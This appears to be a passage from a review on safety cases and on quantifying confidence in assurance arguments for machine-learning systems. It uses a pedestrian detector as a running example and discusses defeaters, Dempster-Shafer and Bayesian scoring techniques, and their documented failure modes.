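Statistics can describe the uncertainty at levels 1 and 2. Level 3 may require subjective probabilities or a theory of evidence such as Dempster-Shafer, and level 4 allows only qualitative judgement. Burton and Herd use "high confidence" only for arguments with no more than mild uncertainty at every level. By this standard, reviewing 6 million daytime scenes instead of 3,000 would greatly reduce uncertainty at level 2, but the argument would still be weak because levels 3 and 4 would not change.

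When uncertainty at level 4 is severe, they suggest changing what the system has to do. For pedestrian recognition, the car could react to all obstacles, so that safety depends less on the definition of a pedestrian. This would help wheelchair users, but the car might also brake for a plastic bag. Paterson and colleagues note that unexpected braking for false stop signs can cause rear-end collisions, so the developer would also need evidence about false alarms.

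### From a gap in the data to an accident

An assessor also needs to know whether a weakness in the data could hurt someone. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a failure develops. A limitation in the training data or the model's design causes an insufficiency in the trained model. An input called a triggering condition exposes the insufficiency and produces an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure if the rest of the machine-learning system does not compensate for it.

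For the pedestrian detector, the cause is that the training frames lack wheelchair users at dusk. The insufficiency is that the network does not distinguish them from shopping trolleys. The triggering condition is a wheelchair user crossing at dusk, and the error is the output "no pedestrian". If no other check corrects this output, the car does not brake.

Burton groups the evidence that can interrupt this chain into four categories:

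- Direct measurement estimates how often the whole machine-learning system fails, for example in tests on representative scenes.
- Evaluation of insufficiencies looks for specific weaknesses in the model, such as a high miss rate in one condition.
- Operation-time measures detect or correct errors while the car drives. A comparison with radar is an example.
- Design-time measures change the system or its data, for example by adding frames of wheelchair users.

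The categories depend on each other. Suppose the detector misses 40% of wheelchair users at dusk and a radar check catches 90% of those misses, so the whole system misses 4%. An assessor should ask what evidence supports the 90% figure, because a radar classifier trained on recordings from the same drives could have the same gap. Burton warns that for some kinds of error, such as missed pedestrians, there may be no effective measure during operation. The argument then depends more on the data and the design.

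His formal definition of safety also shows how an assumption can hide a gap. For every input that satisfies the assumptions A about the environment, the system's output must satisfy the guarantees G. The measured failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{number of inputs that satisfy } A \text{ but violate } G}{\text{number of inputs that satisfy } A}.$$

If A includes "pedestrians stand, walk or run", a wheelchair user does not satisfy A and counts in neither number, so the detector could miss every wheelchair user in the test set without raising λ. The rate also gives every test input equal weight, so it is accurate only if conditions appear in the test set in the same proportions as on the road.

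The model is a way of organising an analysis, and Burton reports no experiment with it. He writes that researchers still have to use both engineering judgement and statistical study to establish how the causes of insufficiencies lead to errors and failures. Until they do, a developer can say that missing frames might cause an accident but will have difficulty saying how likely that is.

### Recording objections and residual doubts

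EviDent-ML's quality assurance case attaches experts' belief masses to claims about data, and other researchers calculate a confidence score for a whole argument. Developers can also record doubt in words. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which developers write objections into the safety case and answer them there. Bloomfield and Rushby developed the method mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, but objections to a dataset fit the same format.

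Their method separates what a piece of evidence measures from what the developer wants to conclude. They illustrate this with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. This seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour, but the data came only from planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were few holes, since planes hit there had not come back. The same problem affects data from a car that uploads frames only when its detector fires.

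Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. By this test, the second team's label check is weak evidence that the labelling instructions are correct, because it would find few missing labels even if the instructions were wrong.

An objection in the safety case is called a defeater. The developer attaches it to the claim, evidence or reasoning step in doubt, then investigates. If the objection proves right, the developer has to change the argument and possibly the system. If it proves wrong, the developer can leave it in the safety case with an explanation of why, so that an assessor with the same worry finds an answer. The table shows three invented entries for the pedestrian detector.

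| Objection | Investigation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators may have skipped wheelchair users | The team reads the instructions and finds that they exclude seated people | Confirmed: the team relabels the frames, retrains the detector and tests it again |
| Some "dusk" frames may come from cameras with wrong clocks | The team compares time stamps with sunset times and the brightness of the frames | Refuted: the reasons stay in the safety case |
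| Some boxes are a few pixels too wide | The team widens boxes deliberately and finds no effect on braking | Accepted as a residual doubt |

This record shows how hard the developer searched for gaps, which a plain list of gaps does not. It distinguishes a team that raised and refuted forty objections from one that raised none, even if both end with no known gaps.

A residual doubt is an objection that the developer cannot or chooses not to remove. Bloomfield and Rushby judge it by its risk, which combines the chance that the developer was wrong to accept the doubt with the worst possible consequence. They use four categories:

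- Significant: the risk of a single doubt is above the threshold for concern, so the developer must remove or reduce it.
- Minor: each doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts is small enough that the total stays below the threshold.
- Negligible: even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold.

The lack of training data showing wheelchair users at dusk would be significant, because the worst consequence is a death and the chance of meeting such a person is not remote. Before releasing the system, the developer would have to film the missing frames, add a safeguard or restrict the operational domain, rather than only list the gap. The doubt about the boxes is minor or negligible, depending on how many similar doubts the safety case contains.

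The method also treats a claim as unsupported while any objection to it is unresolved, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the safety case. This prevents a developer from using a lot of good evidence to hide a serious question, but it also gives a team close to its release date a reason not to write the question down. Assessors can counter this by adding their own objections, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow, and the nine areas of Banks and Ashmore would be a good source of them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that people still need to evaluate how best to raise and manage objections in practice, and they are looking for systematic ways to generate them.

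## Can a numerical confidence score for a safety argument be trusted?

When a safety case includes written objections, the assessor has to combine many separate judgements into one decision. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed doing this with a calculation. An analyst gives a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these numbers into a confidence score for the top claim.

### Passing confidence up the diagram

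Confidence propagation starts at the bottom of the safety case. The analyst assigns a number for how strongly each test result or count supports the claim directly above it. When several claims support a larger one, a rule combines their numbers, and the analyst repeats this until the top claim has a number.

A confidence score for a safety argument depends on the rules and weights used to combine the evidence, as well as on the evidence itself. Suppose the claim that the pedestrian data meet their requirements rests on two smaller claims, and an analyst is 0.9 confident that the labels are accurate and 0.5 confident that the data are complete. Averaging these values gives 0.70, multiplying them gives 0.45, and taking the smaller gives 0.50. Belief-based methods use separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty instead of a single probability, but they also need a rule wherever claims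 are combined.

### Twelve techniques under test

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve techniques from fifteen papers. NASA published the report, and a version appeared in the journal *Safety Science* in 2017. Six of the techniques use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, such as Jøsang's work on opinions. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables where the probability of each depends on the ones feeding into it. One uses weighted averages.

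For each technique, they noted its proposers' claims and evidence. They then tried to reproduce the published example and altered it to see whether the result still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on misuse. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce and one had an example unsuitable for altering.

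Their clearest case concerns a Dempster-Shafer technique that Ayoub and colleagues published in 2013. An imaginary system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a mathematical proof about the software supports the claim that the hazard has been eliminated, with belief 0.8, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.1. For hazard 21, Dempster's rule combines a fault analysis and test results to give belief 0.815, disbelief 0.111 and uncertainty 0.074. The technique then averages these values across all 21 hazards, weighting each hazard equally.

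| Version of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is sound | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The proof for hazard 20 is worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating records show hazard 21 happening far too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

In the second version, someone entered the wrong premises into the proof software, which lowers belief in the claim about hazard 20 to 0.05. In the third, the operating records lower belief in the claim about hazard 21 from 0.815 to 0.326. The score for the top-level claim hardly changes in either case. Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument whose uncertainty was very high relative to its belief, and all three versions pass that test.

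Dempster's rule gave a sensible result for the operating records, but the averaging one level up hid it. In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, by contrast, the fault came from Dempster's rule itself. Yager's rule would not help here, because even if belief in the claim about hazard 21 fell to 0, the average would still be 16/21, or 0.76.

### The opposite error

A technique by Cyra and Górski, also based on Dempster-Shafer theory, has the reverse problem. For claims that must all hold, it multiplies the beliefs. Graydon and Holloway compared two systems with 20 hazards each:

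- In one system, the analyst is certain that the developer has dealt with 4 hazards, has very high confidence about 13 and has high confidence about 3.
- In the other, the analyst is certain about 19 hazards and has almost no evidence about the remaining one.

Both systems get the same verdict, "with very low confidence acceptable". An assessor would want to treat them differently, since the first has ordinary doubts spread over many claims and the second has one serious gap. Multiplying confidence scores can give a low result even when each score is high. Twenty independent claims at 0.95 each give 0.36, and forty give 0.13.

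Graydon and Holloway also objected that a score can depend on how the analyst divides up the hazards. They took the 21-hazard argument with the worthless proof and merged the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence. They report that belief falls from 0.765 to 0.079, but that figure is consistent with dividing by 21, although only three hazards are left. Dividing by three gives a belief of 0.555 and an uncertainty of 0.075. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because an arbitrary choice moves the score by 0.21. However, contrary to the review, the merged argument would pass Ayoub and colleagues' test.

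### Distrusting the list, and filling in the form

A Bayesian-network technique by Zhao and colleagues calculates confidence that a system is safe from the claim that the developer has eliminated each hazard on a list. In the published example, the analyst is 85% confident that the list is complete, and the calculated confidence in safety is 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. For the pedestrian detector, an assessor who had almost no confidence that the developer's list of pedestrian types was complete could still calculate high confidence in the data.

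The other technique, by Nair and colleagues, scores a hazard log using questions such as whether the checker is independent of the author and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers who are known to be incompetent but work independently and attend their training sessions. Every answer could still be an emphatic yes, because a record of incompetence is information on competence. A datasheet scored by whether each question has an answer would have the same weakness.

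### What evidence the proposers had

Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge small arguments, then compared their verdicts with the formula's. The typical difference was between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on the rating scale. When students judged the same argument twice, their two verdicts differed by nearly as much, 0.62 to 1.03 steps. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the formula's parameters, and agreement with the students doesn't show that the students were right.

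Nair and colleagues asked 21 safety experts whether their approach would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed or strongly agreed and eight were neutral. The experts had watched a presentation about the approach but had no data on its accuracy, so their answers show how much it appealed to them.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that without strong, direct evidence there is no plausible justification for relying on any of these confidence-scoring techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong. Their counterexamples are extreme cases built to expose a weakness, so they show that a formula can mislead but not how often it would. The proposers could respond with experiments showing that a technique works well on typical arguments, but worked examples would not be enough. A score may do more harm than an equally untested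 verbal judgement, because readers tend to trust numbers more.

### Choosing the formula by how the claims are related

Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method for recording objections appeared in the previous section, have since replied in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). They treat confidence as a subjective probability and drop the idea of one rule for every join. They also withdraw their own earlier formulas as general-purpose tools, because these gave very low values at the top of any large argument.

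One of those formulas is still useful as a bound. If two claims A and B have probabilities a and b, and nobody knows how they are related, then

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ P(A \text{ and } B)\ \le\ \min(a,b).$$

Suppose an assessor has a confidence of 0.95 that the detector's labels are accurate and 0.90 that its data cover the listed conditions. The probability that both claims hold is then between 0.85, if the doubts of 0.05 and 0.10 never overlap, and 0.90, if they overlap completely. If the claims are independent, it is 0.855. The lower bound does not assume independence, which is an advantage when both claims are based on the same frames. But it falls quickly as claims are added, to 0.5 with ten claims at 0.95 and to 0 with twenty.

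The calculation changes if two checks support the same claim. Suppose a second team's recheck gives 0.95 confidence in the labels and an automatic search gives 0.90. If the checks fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 0.995. If one check only repeats what the other finds, confidence stays at 0.95. If the team and the search tool both learned from the same labelling instructions, confidence is closer to 0.95 than to 0.995.

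Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their formulas with three claims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the three claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and any dependence is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
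| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.87 |
| All cover the same concerns, with complete overlap | Largest value | 0.90 |
| All cover the same concerns, independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three numbers can give a confidence score anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the formula, so an assessor needs to see the reason for choosing the formula as well as the result.

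### Does the new method escape the counterexamples?

In response to the 21-hazard example, Bloomfield and Rushby say that reviewers must first judge every claim true and resolve every serious objection. Nobody would accept the claim with the worthless proof as true, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated a score.

This is a good answer, but it relies on the review, not the formula, to protect against a weak claim. For claims about separate hazards, the method still takes an average, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it is not particularly sensitive to one weak claim among many. With 19 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.60, the equal-weight average is 0.93. Reviewers must decide whether to accept the claim at 0.60 as true, and the method sets no threshold for that decision. An analyst who looks at the separate numbers will notice the 0.60, and Bloomfield and Rushby give that as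 one of the uses of the calculation.

Dividing up hazards can raise an averaged confidence score unless the weights follow the risk rather than the number of hazards listed. Take two hazards of equal weight with confidence 0.95 and 0.50, which average 0.725. If the analyst splits the first into ten parts, each with confidence 0.95, and gives all eleven hazards equal weight, the score rises to 0.909. If the ten parts share the original weight of one half, it stays at 0.725. The method's proponents dismiss the objection about dividing up hazards as contrived, since an argument usually divides naturally, but weighting by risk is a better reply.

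In Zhao and colleagues' example, the method multiplies 90% confidence in the claims about hazards by the original 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, which gives 76.5%. When the assessor distrusts the list, the result falls to about 0.1%. Confidence should fall in that case, but as a probability, 0.1% would mean the assessor is almost sure the system is unsafe. A worthless list is not evidence of danger, so the figure makes sense only as a lower bound.

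The method has no experimental support yet. Bloomfield and Rushby derive it from probability theory and illustrate it with examples, and they say the inputs to one were "plucked from the air". They consider the relations between the numbers more important than the numbers themselves, and want developers to use the scores mainly to compare arguments and decide where to spend effort.

### Numbers for frontier AI

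In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried an earlier version of this approach on the most capable general-purpose AI models. They found the numbers hard to justify, but working them out helped to improve the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby recalculate the confidence in one of Barrett and colleagues' examples, the claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires monitoring to detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the system to go offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, which leaves a confidence of 0, while multiplying the three confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here because each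 step is defined on the condition that the previous one succeeded.

The 22% product is exact only if the three estimates are. If all three were 10 points higher, it would be 35%, and if they were 10 points lower, it would be 12%. The calculation is more useful for comparing improvements, and a developer could act on that comparison without believing the 22%. Raising detection to 90% would nearly double the result, to 41%, while raising the update step to 90% would add only about two points.

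### Knowledge that the number leaves out

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, a paper for the European Safety and Reliability conference. They argue that a number does not show how it was calculated, and that the strength of the knowledge behind the inputs is lost as they are combined up through the argument, so a reader cannot tell how far to trust the result. The paper takes no position on the merits of the individual techniques.

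One proposal is to mark each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent and representative, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its methods are sound. If the justification for a reasoning step is not marked true, the conclusion is uncertain, regardless of how the other claims are marked.

Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. The developer wants to claim that it does as well as experts who inspect a structure up close, but the evidence only shows that it matches experts looking at the same photographs. Experts might find more cracks on site than in pictures, and nobody knows whether they do. That doubt alone makes the top claim uncertain, however good the test results are. The same reasoning would apply to a pedestrian detector that matches its annotators on frames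 recorded at dusk, if a person on the pavement might have seen people the annotators missed.

No amount of good evidence elsewhere can offset such a doubt. The drawback is that a trivial doubt has the same effect as a serious one. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think any remaining uncertainty should prompt more work. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

### What practitioners use

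*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real safety or security cases and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on cases for the automotive industry, six for defence and four for aviation.

All 19 participants used review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters, the written objections described earlier, and nine had used checklists. One participant's organisation had produced a safety case for each release of its product. When it first wrote objections, it found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. Another participant thought people rely too much on peer review.

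In interviews by Diemert and colleagues, practitioners preferred qualitative methods of assessing confidence and had concerns about quantitative ones. The barriers to using any method included extra work, poor guidance, subjectivity and doubts about trustworthiness. Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite the study, add that participants doubted whether a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number". Diemert and colleagues recruited participants from their own professional networks, so these views may not represent the whole field. The interviews are also evidence of what practitioners trust, not of which methods work.

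Diemert (2026) tries to meet these concerns with a method called Certus, described in the University of Victoria thesis *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*. Analysts state belief in words, such as "very high belief", and a small programming language specifies how the beliefs combine, including the effect of objections. Diemert evaluated Certus through a case study and analyses of properties such as stability, sensitivity and scalability. The calculation could do well on these tests and still be wrong about which systems are safe. The thesis also reports interviews with practitioners, but they appear to be the interviews already discussed, so they do not add a second sample.

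### Which dataset proposals survive the objections

Proposed confidence scores for datasets differ in how easily a gap in the safety argument can go unnoticed. The safest is a figure for a single claim calculated from counts, such as a rule-of-three bound or a Beta distribution for the share of correct labels. No confidence is passed from one claim to another, so no gap can be hidden that way. An assessor still has to ask whether the sample resembles real road conditions.

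Herd and Burton's discount for coverage has the same fault as the 21-hazard average, since a complete lack of wheelchair users at dusk barely lowered the detector's score. The class-balance measure of Ouattara and colleagues has a similar fault, since a traffic-sign dataset missing one of its 43 classes would still have 98% of them balanced if the rest were. *CUBICS* avoids the fault by giving a separate opinion for each driving situation, as long as those opinions are not combined.

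It is harder to say whether these objections apply to EviDent-ML. Dey and Lee use Yager's rule, which keeps conflict between experts visible within one requirement, but the objections concern the next step, where the masses for many requirements are multiplied into one. This did not hide the missing wheelchair users in the earlier two-requirement example. With 20 requirements at 0.95, though, the product is 0.36, the same as for a dataset that certainly meets 19 requirements and probably fails one. The masses for each requirement are therefore more informative than the product.

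Recorded objections and lists of unmet requirements escape the problem of masking, but they give no score to compare datasets with.

### A controlled test

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for a technique that scores confidence. It should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when it is applied to different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Higher confidence should also go with fewer accidents. This last test is hard to carry out for whole systems, since accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential. It is much easier for datasets, because researchers can damage a dataset on purpose and measure the consequences.

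Researchers could prepare 24 versions of one carefully labelled pedestrian dataset. Some would be intact, and others would have a missing group, a labelling error shared by all annotators, or copied frames that inflate the counts. Whoever chooses the faults should not work from the assessors' list of requirements, or the test would cover only the gaps the assessors already had in mind. The researchers would train the same detector on each version and measure its miss rate for every group on separate frames, without showing the assessors the results.

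The researchers would then assign assessors at random to one of three ways of working, with the same documents and the same time:

- They judge each requirement, and a formula combines the judgements into one score.
- They judge each requirement in the same way but get no combined score.
- They review the documents and write down objections.

Finally, every assessor would state a probability that the detector's miss rate is below, say, 5% in every group. Researchers would have to convert any belief masses into probabilities, as subjective logic does. They could then score each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false). An assessor who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25, so a useful technique has to average well below that. Giving some assessors a list with the daylight requirements split into ten would show whether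 the confidence score depends on how the list is drawn up.

Barrett and colleagues' findings are the reason for including the second group. If its members predict the failures as well as those who receive a combined score, the benefit comes from answering the questions, and developers could keep the questions and omit the score.
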